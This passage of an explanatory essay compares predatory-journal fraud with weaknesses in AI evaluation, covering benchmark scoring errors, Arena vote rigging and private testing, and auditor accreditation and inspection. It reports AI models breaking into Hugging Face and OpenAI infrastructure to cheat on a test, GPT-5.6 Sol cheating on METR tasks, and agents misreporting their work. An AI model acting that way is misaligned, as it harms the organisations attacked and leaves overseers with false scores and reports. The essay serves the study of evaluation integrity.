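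- Hugging Face found no evidence that it had tampered with public models or datasets, and verified that the company's published software was clean.
- The company was still assessing whether the breach had affected data belonging to partners or customers.

Hugging Face closed the intruder's route, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible. In a later technical report, OpenAI said the models had also attacked its own research infrastructure. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. OpenAI described the behaviour as an unintended byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the test. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent had infiltrated at least one other company, Modal Labs.

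Hugging Face's later findings were also fairly reassuring. It found no unauthorised change to its published software and, on the machines it examined, no bulk copying from databases or writing to them. But Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that even if the logs investigators reviewed show no bulk copying, data could still have left by another route.

This was a real intrusion at a host of benchmark data, but the published findings don't show that anyone changed a benchmark or a public score. The test was internal, so stolen answers would have misled OpenAI's own researchers first. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejected the idea that the agent had gone rogue. "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically," he said. The nearest equivalent in publishing is an author who breaks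 into the editor's account, except that OpenAI hadn't asked its models to break in.

An intruder who could change public datasets might do more harm. Orduña-Malea notes that attackers like university portals partly because one portal may host many journals. A site that hosts many benchmarks is attractive for the same reason. Someone who quietly changed a few answers in a widely used test could lower every model's score, or every score except that of a model whose developer knew about the changes.

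### Mistakes in the scoring code

A benchmark's scores can also be wrong because its own creators made a mistake. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an example from tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools. In tasks about ticket rules, an agent that returned nothing counted as successful.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the rules don't allow. A good agent reads the rules, refuses and leaves the booking unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so a program that checks only the booking's final state passes both. If 30 out of 100 tasks were like this, the agent that did nothing would score 30% and beat an honest agent that solved 25 tasks.

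Scoring code can be too strict as well. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes eight valid solutions that automatic checkers missed in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer. The agents had solved the tasks in ways the checkers didn't cover. Loosening the check can cause the opposite error. If a task requires a particular program, a checker that looks only at the finished file will pass an agent that used another one. The review therefore recommends testing each checker on correct and incorrect solutions.

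Changing a definition can also move a ranking. In autumn 2026 Arena changed its measure of how reliably agents use the command line, so that a session without failures now counts in a model's favour. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that many models shifted as a result. Arena explained the change publicly and promised recalculated scores, as one would hope. But a customer who chose a model based on the old measure might have chosen differently under the new one.

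Benchmark builders have started to look for these faults systematically. The 2025 review turned its findings into a checklist for designing tasks, scoring answers and reporting results. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) follows this checklist in a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. Pilot runs had exposed shortcuts, so the tested agent no longer has access to the final test data or computes its own score. A second agent does the scoring, and a third checks the record of each attempt for signs of gaming.

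*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) checks scores that a benchmark has already recorded, using the saved record of each attempt, the grading code and repeated runs. It can catch a pass that the benchmark's own grader doesn't reproduce, or an agent that earned its pass but gave a false account of what it had done.

These checks matter more as models improve, because a capable model may find a scoring flaw that its developer doesn't know about. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks didn't require anyone at either organisation to be dishonest.

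### Rigging the votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has no answer key to steal, because it ranks models by visitors' votes. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for estimating skill from contests between pairs. If two models have scores A and B, the chance that the first one wins is:

P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A) ÷ 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests, and one with a 20-point lead should win about 53%.

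A voting-based leaderboard works only if voters don't know which model wrote each answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google, Berkeley and other institutions, tested whether an attacker could find out. They collected answers from 22 models and trained a simple classifier to recognise a chosen model by its wording. With suitable questions, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time for most models.

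They then simulated dishonest voting on an offline copy of the leaderboard. Moving the second-ranked model to first place took about 700 votes, and moving the fifth-ranked model there took about 3,100. Because the chosen model would be missing from most contests, the attacker would need to go through roughly 45,000 and 206,000 contests, respectively, to cast those votes. At one contest a minute, 206,000 would take a person more than 3,400 hours, so the attacker would need to automate the work or hire many people.

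*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient approach, which also rigs votes between other models. Chatbot Arena estimates all the scores together, so a vote between two models can affect a third. If model A has often beaten model B, a win for B over a strong rival raises A's score too. In simulations using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, Min and colleagues found that hundreds of dishonest new votes could be enough to improve a model's rank. In one simulation, rigging moved a small model up 15 places, while ordinary voting moved it up one.

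Neither team cast dishonest votes on the live site, where attacks would probably be harder because Arena already had bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote. Both teams warned Arena in 2024, months before they published, and the first team worked with Arena on further defences, including login and a test to tell people from bots. At the time, Arena said it wasn't aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. That is mildly reassuring, though a successful attack would look like ordinary votes.

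Like fake reviewers at journals, dishonest voters would corrupt the judgments the platform depends on without breaking into anything.

### Testing in private and publishing the best score

The best-documented dispute about a benchmark platform concerns practices that Arena allowed. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from 2 million contests and found that large developers had tested many unnamed versions of their models before release. From January to March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. The developer saw each version's results, but the public saw scores only for versions the developer released.

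Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these developers and had asked Arena why it showed Cohere's model less often than others. They disclose this in the paper. Their statistical argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Each score is partly luck, so the highest of several scores will tend to be too high:

E[max(score₁, …, scoreₙ)] > E[score of one version]

Cohere tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. It also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

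It is less clear how much a developer could gain from this. In the paper's summary of its simulation, testing ten versions adds about 100 points to the best score, but the main text gives about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena replied that such numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in. Arena also said the scores of Cohere's identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

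That last point is true, but it doesn't refute the paper, because a developer that can pick the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The margins of error for the identical copies were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. The highest of 27 scores is on average about two standard errors above the mean, so a developer that tested 27 identical models and picked the highest score would gain roughly 20 points by luck. Arena's figure of 11 points is plausible with more votes per model, but luck alone probably can't explain a gain of 100.

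A larger gain would have to come from real differences between versions, and Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. This is reasonable if the version that Arena's voters prefer is also better for other users, but a developer could instead choose a version that is only better at pleasing those voters.

Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 to Arena, named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, that was customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and had not interpreted its policy as Arena expected. Arena released more than 2,000 of the contests for inspection and said it would add the version Meta had released publicly.

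Private testing also gives a developer more of the questions that Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how far a model would rise on the real leaderboard. The experiment suggests that training on Arena data helps a model with similar questions, though the benefits on other tasks were limited.

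The two sides also disagreed about whether the rules were fair. Arena said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic groups and suspected that only some developers knew about the policy. In response, Arena promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several versions, which suggests that the earlier wording was not entirely clear.

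### What Arena has changed

Arena has fixed some of this. In September 2025 it began to label the scores of privately tested models "preliminary" until they had received enough new votes after release, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, a developer that wants an early score must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Llama 4's customised entry would have broken this rule.

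Singh and colleagues had recommended five changes, and the April 2026 rules adopt only some of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Not adopted. Only the developer sees private results, and it can withdraw a version during testing |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Not adopted. Every developer can test several, if Arena has capacity |
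| Remove open and closed models at equal rates | Not adopted. The rules give reasons for removing a model but no quota |
| Show models most often where their scores are uncertain | Partly adopted. Chances are usually equal, but new and leading models can appear more often |
| List all removed models | Adopted |

The main remaining problem is that scores from private tests are not published. Willison complained in 2025 that Arena's reply had skipped this point. If developers can test dozens of versions and show the public only the best one, they have an incentive to keep trying, and nobody else learns how the other versions did. New votes reduce the effect of luck on the published score, but they don't show how many versions the developer tested.

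### Paying for the questions

A platform's owner or sponsor may see questions that other developers can't, as OpenAI did when it paid for FrontierMath. OpenAI promised not to train on the problems, but outsiders can't easily check this. A developer could also keep such a promise and still use the questions to improve its score, by testing ten versions of a model on them and releasing the best one. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with FrontierMath, but the possibility is a reason to disclose a sponsor's access whenever a benchmark publishes that sponsor's score.

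*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of private evaluators, which hide some or all of their methods or data. This secrecy is easier to accept when the questions are hidden equally from all developers. If a developer sponsors the benchmark and can see questions its rivals can't, the secrecy protects that developer's advantage.

Epoch AI eventually disclosed the funding, so readers could then take OpenAI's role into account. The disclosure came too late for anyone who had already relied on the benchmark without knowing who had funded it.

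### Does "hacked" fit?

These cases have different causes, and only some of them involve anyone attacking a platform.

| Case | Type of failure | Does "hacked" fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews through editors' accounts at Elsevier | Intrusion | Yes |
| The connected editors at *PLOS ONE* | Suspected manipulation from within | Yes, in Orduña-Malea's broad sense |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Intrusion | Yes for the host, though there is no known change to a benchmark |
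| Vote rigging on Arena | Manipulation, in simulations only | It would, if somebody did it on the live site |
| Private testing on Arena | Manipulation within the rules | No |
| Meta's customised Llama 4 entry | Misleading entry under a disputed rule | No |
| Faulty checkers in agent benchmarks | Apparently honest error | No |
| OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath | Conflict of interest | No |

The list isn't a random sample, so we can't use it to estimate how common each type is. But it shows that a ranking can mislead people even when nobody has broken in and perhaps nobody has broken a rule. Calling all of these platforms "hacked" would be unfair to the people who run them, and better security wouldn't have stopped Meta from testing 27 versions of a model.

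The closest parallel to the *PLOS ONE* editors would be an employee of a benchmark platform who secretly helped one developer. None of the AI cases here involves such a person, who would be hard to catch. Richardson and colleagues could compare thousands of editors across more than a quarter of a million articles and use retractions to identify the articles that had gone wrong. Singh and colleagues had only 243 models, and leaderboards have no equivalent of a retraction. If an employee leaked the questions to one developer, outsiders might see only an unusually high score, which they would also expect from a good new model.

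## Which defences against fraudulent journals would work for AI evaluation?

Librarians, publishers and researchers have been fighting fraudulent journals since about 2010, mostly with lists, identity checks and undercover tests. These defences have counterparts in AI evaluation, but none works against every kind of fraud. A register can expose a forged report, for example, but it can't show whether a registered auditor did any work.

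| Defence | Sham audit | Counterfeit evaluator | Corrupted benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register of auditors and certificates | No | Yes, if the reader looks | No |
| Accreditation | Partly | Only with a register | No |
| Inspection of finished audits | Yes | No | No |
| AEF-1, a standard for evaluators | Only if evaluators follow it | No | No |
| Planted faults | Yes | No | Yes, for faulty scoring code |
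| Signed results | No | Yes, with a register | Only for changes made after signing |
| Private test sets | No | No | Yes, for memorised answers |
| Independent reruns | Yes, for public models | Often | Yes, with separate scoring code |

### Lists of bad journals and lists of good ones

Jeffrey Beall compared publishers' websites and emails with his own criteria and published a free list of those he suspected. The list was useful to readers. In John Bohannon's test with the fake cancer paper, publishers on the list accepted the paper far more often than those in the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ). But 18% of the listed publishers that reached a decision rejected it, as a good journal should. Beall also listed MDPI in 2014 and removed it the next year after an appeal.

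Jeffrey Beall made the decisions about his list of predatory publishers largely alone, which made him an easy target. In 2013, OMICS threatened to sue him for $1 billion. He took the list down in January 2017, and later wrote that he had faced intense pressure from his university and feared for his job. The university said the decision was his own.

Cabells, an American company, launched a commercial replacement a few months later. Its staff check journals against more than 60 criteria and record which ones each journal has broken, so readers can judge for themselves and the journal can appeal. But Cabells charges for access, which shuts out many of the researchers who most need a warning. It also has a commercial interest in people worrying about predatory journals.

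A list of bad journals doesn't show whether an unlisted journal has been cleared or never examined. A list of sham AI auditors would have the same problem, because a firm could close and reopen under a new name. Companies much richer than OMICS might also sue a private person who compiled such a list. An official list of auditors that had lost their accreditation would be safer, since each firm would have had a chance to defend itself first.

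Unlike Beall, who listed suspect journals, the DOAJ lists journals that have applied and been accepted, so a reader can treat a journal's absence as a reason to look more closely. At first it admitted too many bad journals, as Bohannon's test showed. In 2014 the DOAJ introduced stricter criteria and made about 10,000 journals reapply. Two years later it removed some 3,300 that had not sent a valid application in time. Some of those were probably honest journals with disorganised editors. Measuring how much the list improved would require repeating Bohannon's test.

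An approved list should be easier to run for frontier AI auditors than for journals, because there are so few auditors. A reader could reasonably distrust an auditor missing from a complete list of 30 names, but not a journal missing from a list of 21,000, because that list leaves out many good journals.

### Registers and signatures

Hijacked journals appear on approved lists under the real journal's name, so readers need a separate check on identity. Orduña-Malea recommends comparing the site's web address with the publisher's, clicking an article's DOI to see where it leads, and looking the DOI up in Crossref. He also suggests checking whether the editors are genuine, how quickly the journal accepts papers, and whether the real journal charges a fee. These checks catch careless hijackers but miss one who has bought the journal's old address and registered real DOIs. A predatory journal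 also passes the first three checks, because its address and DOIs are its own.

The AI counterpart would be a public register with an entry for each auditor and each certificate. A certificate's entry would list the customer, the product and version, the scope of the work and the expiry date. A hospital that received a report from an unknown "Council for AI Safety Standards" could search the register and find that the council had no entry. The SEC could have done the same with Uptime Council, the auditor that Deepak Jain allegedly invented to certify his own data centre.

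Readers would have to find the register themselves rather than follow a link in the report. Orduña-Malea notes that fraudulent journals often link to the real site to look credible. The register's staff would also have to confirm any change of address with the auditor through a contact they already knew, because hijackers got their links into Scopus by posing as editors. Part of such a system already exists for ordinary certificates in IAF CertSearch, a public database of accredited certificates that the International Accreditation Forum opened in 2019.

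A **digital signature** would reveal that a vendor had changed "AAL-1" to "AAL-2" in a genuine report, which a register entry wouldn't do unless it included the level. The evaluator's software uses a secret key to compute a signature from the exact contents of the file. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has altered even one character. An evaluator could also sign benchmark scores, so that investors could tell a real ranking from a doctored copy.

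Digital signatures work only if readers know who owns the key. A forger can create a key in the name of an invented auditor within seconds, so the register should list each auditor's public key. Signatures also don't show whether the auditor did the work, and at least one of the suspect Delve reports was digitally signed.

### Accrediting the auditors

An accreditation body normally examines an audit firm's procedures and staff qualifications, and watches the staff carry out an audit, before accrediting the firm. Publishing has no real equivalent, though the DOAJ and Scopus make some of the same checks when they select journals.

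Certifiers of AI management systems can already get accreditation. In 2025 the international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for firms that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A customer that insisted on an accredited certificate would rule out the easiest sham, in which a firm with no relevant staff sells certificates.

Frontier audits have nothing comparable. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, points out that the state's law describes a profession that doesn't exist. Governments have begun to write guidance, but an auditor can't lose its licence for ignoring it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) in July, and the EU's AI Office has reported on a workshop about evaluators'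 qualifications and independence.

Developers have agreed to hire auditors without waiting for anyone to settle who is qualified. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the six companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. The companies have until January 31 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, so the auditors may sign their contracts before anyone knows what they will be auditing against. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

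An accreditation scheme would have to cover very different skills. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, but neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiers of certification with endorsements for particular specialities, so an auditor might have an endorsement for cybersecurity but not for biological weapons.

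Many of the people who recommend accreditation would benefit from it. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, and several of Brundage's co-authors work for evaluators. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, says openly that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. This is a fair argument, since cheap sham audits do drive out careful ones. But established firms could use strict entry rules to keep out new competitors, including small research groups that know more about AI models than any accounting firm.

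Accreditation also isn't enough by itself, as the regularly recertified but often dishonest auditors in Gujarat showed.

### Inspecting finished audits

Brundage and colleagues therefore also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. It would be a non-profit, the government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

The PCAOB normally inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some finished audits, read the auditors' working papers and question the people who did the work. They publish a report on the deficient audits without naming the clients. Their criticisms of the firm's general quality control stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

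Inspection is probably the best defence against sham audits, because an inspector can see the work behind an audit report and its readers can't. If an auditor claims to have tested 40 safeguards, the inspector can ask for the 40 results. Journals have never had an inspector like this. An inspector with a right to read the reviews would have solved the problem that made the Ottawa group leave peer review out of its definition of predatory journals.

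Suppose an accounting firm signs 500 vendor reports a year and 10% of them are shams. An inspector who opens one file at random has a 10% chance of finding a sham, one who opens five has a 41% chance, and one who opens 20 has an 88% chance. Frontier AI auditors would do so few audits that the inspector could read every file, so a developer also couldn't hope that its file wouldn't be picked.

Some financial auditors are careless despite being inspected, and the recent upheaval at the PCAOB shows that an inspector can lose staff and political independence. An inspector of AI auditors would also have to recruit from the same few hundred specialists as the auditors themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and inspectors would probably need them too.

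They also recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay researchers to study the quality of audits and publish their findings. This could start without a new law. The researchers couldn't punish anyone or demand to see working papers, but they could compare published reports. A comparison like that was enough to make the Delve reports look suspicious.

### AEF-1 and conflicts of interest

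Evaluators have also written their own rules. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations. The research group Transluce founded and chairs the network, according to Transluce's *Governance*. SecureBio, a member that helped write AEF-1, has explained how it applies the standard.

| What AEF-1 covers | What SecureBio does |
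|---|---|
| Access | Asks for versions of the model without safety filters, and says in its report if its access was inadequate |
| Conflicts of interest | Discloses any funding, and accepts none that depends on the results |
| Control of the analysis | Chooses its own methods and writes its own public report |
| Transparency | Names the tests, tools, settings and model versions it used |
| Sensitive information | Lets developers point out confidential information, but not remove bad results, and says whether any redactions affect its conclusions |

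The last row addresses the problem that OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. An evaluator's statement that the redactions don't affect the conclusions helps, as long as readers trust the evaluator.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the conflict-of-interest rules have many loopholes. The checklist question is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

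According to Bak-Coleman, one person who worked on an assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at the company, and the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. He links to the disclosures in METR's own report, so readers could evidently find out about it. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, but this lets evaluators decide what is relevant, and people tend to judge their own conflicts leniently.

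He also objects that AEF-1 bars the developer from controlling its evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors, who evaluate from inside the company. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology go further with the panels that write their guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing company can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

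The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for somewhat more. Its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says frontier AI companies shouldn't own or govern embedded evaluators or have other significant business with them. This covers competitors as well as the company under evaluation, although a small investment might not count as ownership. The Forum also asks companies to embed several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagree. If one evaluator softened its findings, another could then contradict it.

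The loopholes Bak-Coleman raises would be fairly easy to close. Asking evaluators about the previous four years and about job offers would deal with the worst of them. An evaluator's hope of being invited back, which he also raises, is harder to address, and so is an evaluator that lies. Evaluators fill in the AEF-1 checklist themselves, so a sham auditor could tick every box. AEF-1 would work better if an inspector checked some of the answers.

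### Planting faults

Bohannon's fake paper and the fake editor Anna O. Szust tested what journals did rather than what they promised. After Bohannon published his results, the Open Access Scholarly Publishers Association ended two publishers' membership and put Sage under review. But each test checked a journal only once, and a journal that knew about the test in advance could easily have behaved well for a month.

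Investigators have used the same method on certifiers. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, submitted 20 invented products to Energy Star, the government's label for energy-efficient goods. It got 15 certified, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. Energy Star then began to require tests by accredited laboratories and certification by an outside body.

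A regulator or a large customer could test AI certifiers by inventing a start-up with no security training, no incident plan and a chatbot that reveals customers' data, then ordering certificates from ten firms. A firm that certified the start-up without noticing these faults would have to explain how it missed them. Such a test might well have caught an auditor that signed whatever Delve's software produced.

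Testing a frontier auditor with an invented company would be harder, because the real companies are well known. The developer and an inspector would instead have to hide faults in a real company, such as an altered test record or a model with a hidden behaviour. Anthropic tried the second kind in 2025, when its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could send the model questions but had no access to its internals or training data, did not. Planted faults can therefore also show how much access an auditor needs.

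One planted fault isn't enough to tell a careful auditor from a careless one. Suppose a careful auditor finds each fault 80% of the time and a careless one 40% of the time, and the inspector passes anyone who finds at least 60% of the faults.

| Faults planted | Needed to pass | Careful auditors that pass | Careless auditors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 94% | 32% |
| 20 | 12 | 99% | 6% |

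A sham auditor that never looked for faults would fail either test. Twenty faults would be a lot to hide in one audit, but an inspector could spread them over several clients or several years. Someone would have to record every planted fault, tell the auditor about them before the final report so that the report didn't describe problems the developer didn't have, and remove them afterwards.

Planted faults also work on benchmarks, where the builders can give the scoring program answers they know to be wrong. This test would have caught the error in the benchmark that gave agents credit for doing nothing. Inspecting or accrediting auditors would not have caught it unless somebody had asked the auditors to examine the scoring code.

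### Hidden questions and repeated tests

Benchmark builders can protect a test from memorised answers by keeping some questions private. SecureBio keeps a separate set of tasks that it doesn't share outside the organisation, and regularly compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. It gives developers only overall scores, so they can't work on particular tasks. It also adds canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that make leaked copies easier to find.

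Suppose an evaluator divides 400 questions at random into a shared half and a hidden half. If a model scores 80% on the shared questions and 60% on the hidden ones, the gap is about 4.5 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. With only 25 questions in each half, the same gap would be about 1.6 standard errors and could easily be luck. Small hidden sets are therefore weak at detecting real gaps, although they are still hard to memorise if nobody has seen them.

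The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has launched a programme to evaluate AI models on blind test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. A government agency doesn't need to sell rankings or attract sponsors, so it has less reason than a company to show one developer the questions. But the agency still has to protect the questions from theft, and outsiders can't check them for mistakes while they are hidden.

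Outsiders can catch some of those mistakes, and some dishonest scores, by rerunning public tests more than once. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that the same input can produce different outputs depending on the model's version, its settings or chance. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in every 100 attempts. An evaluator that asks once will almost certainly see a refusal, and would have to ask about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Two honest evaluators can therefore disagree, so a different result on a single rerun is poor evidence of fraud.

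Rerunning an evaluation with the original scoring code will repeat any mistakes in that code. Researchers who want to check the scoring should write their own program or read a sample of the answers.

### Would fewer certificates mean less fraud?

All of these defences make fraud harder, but they do not reduce demand for the credential. Orduña-Malea thinks this limits what they can do. He says digital certificates for good journals, observatories to monitor quality and penalties for fraud are all worth considering. But he expects fraudulent journals to survive as long as authors feel compelled to publish, because that pressure funds the business. He wants committees to stop treating authorship and citations as proof of merit.

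The lists' record supports him, because when Scopus dropped journals that ARDA was selling places in, ARDA found new ones. But Gujarat is a good counterexample. Factories there still had to submit an audit every year, so demand for the reports didn't fall, yet the reform made false ones much rarer. Demand may explain why somebody will always try to sell a sham, but it doesn't determine how many succeed. A similar reform would be difficult for journals because no regulator has the power over publishers worldwide that Gujarat's regulator had over auditors there.

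A university can reduce demand for fraudulent journals by reading a candidate's three best articles instead of counting them all. A hospital that stopped asking for AI audits, however, would usually have to rely on the developer's own claims. It makes more sense to reduce demand for certificates that customers collect but don't use.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to require frontier audits when they buy AI. The added demand could pay for more good auditors, but it could also repeat the mistake of universities that demanded "international" publications without checking where they appeared. Suppose there are 300 qualified evaluators and a proper audit takes four of them three months, so they can do 300 audits a year. If new rules required 3,000, less qualified people would do the other 2,700, and many of those audits would probably be bad. It would be better to require audits only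 for high-stakes uses at first, and to add more as the number of auditors grows.

For less risky products, a customer could get more useful evidence than a certificate by running its own test on 50 typical cases, or by asking the vendor for its latest penetration test and calling the firm that did it. DeepDelver's company lost several deals over questions like these.
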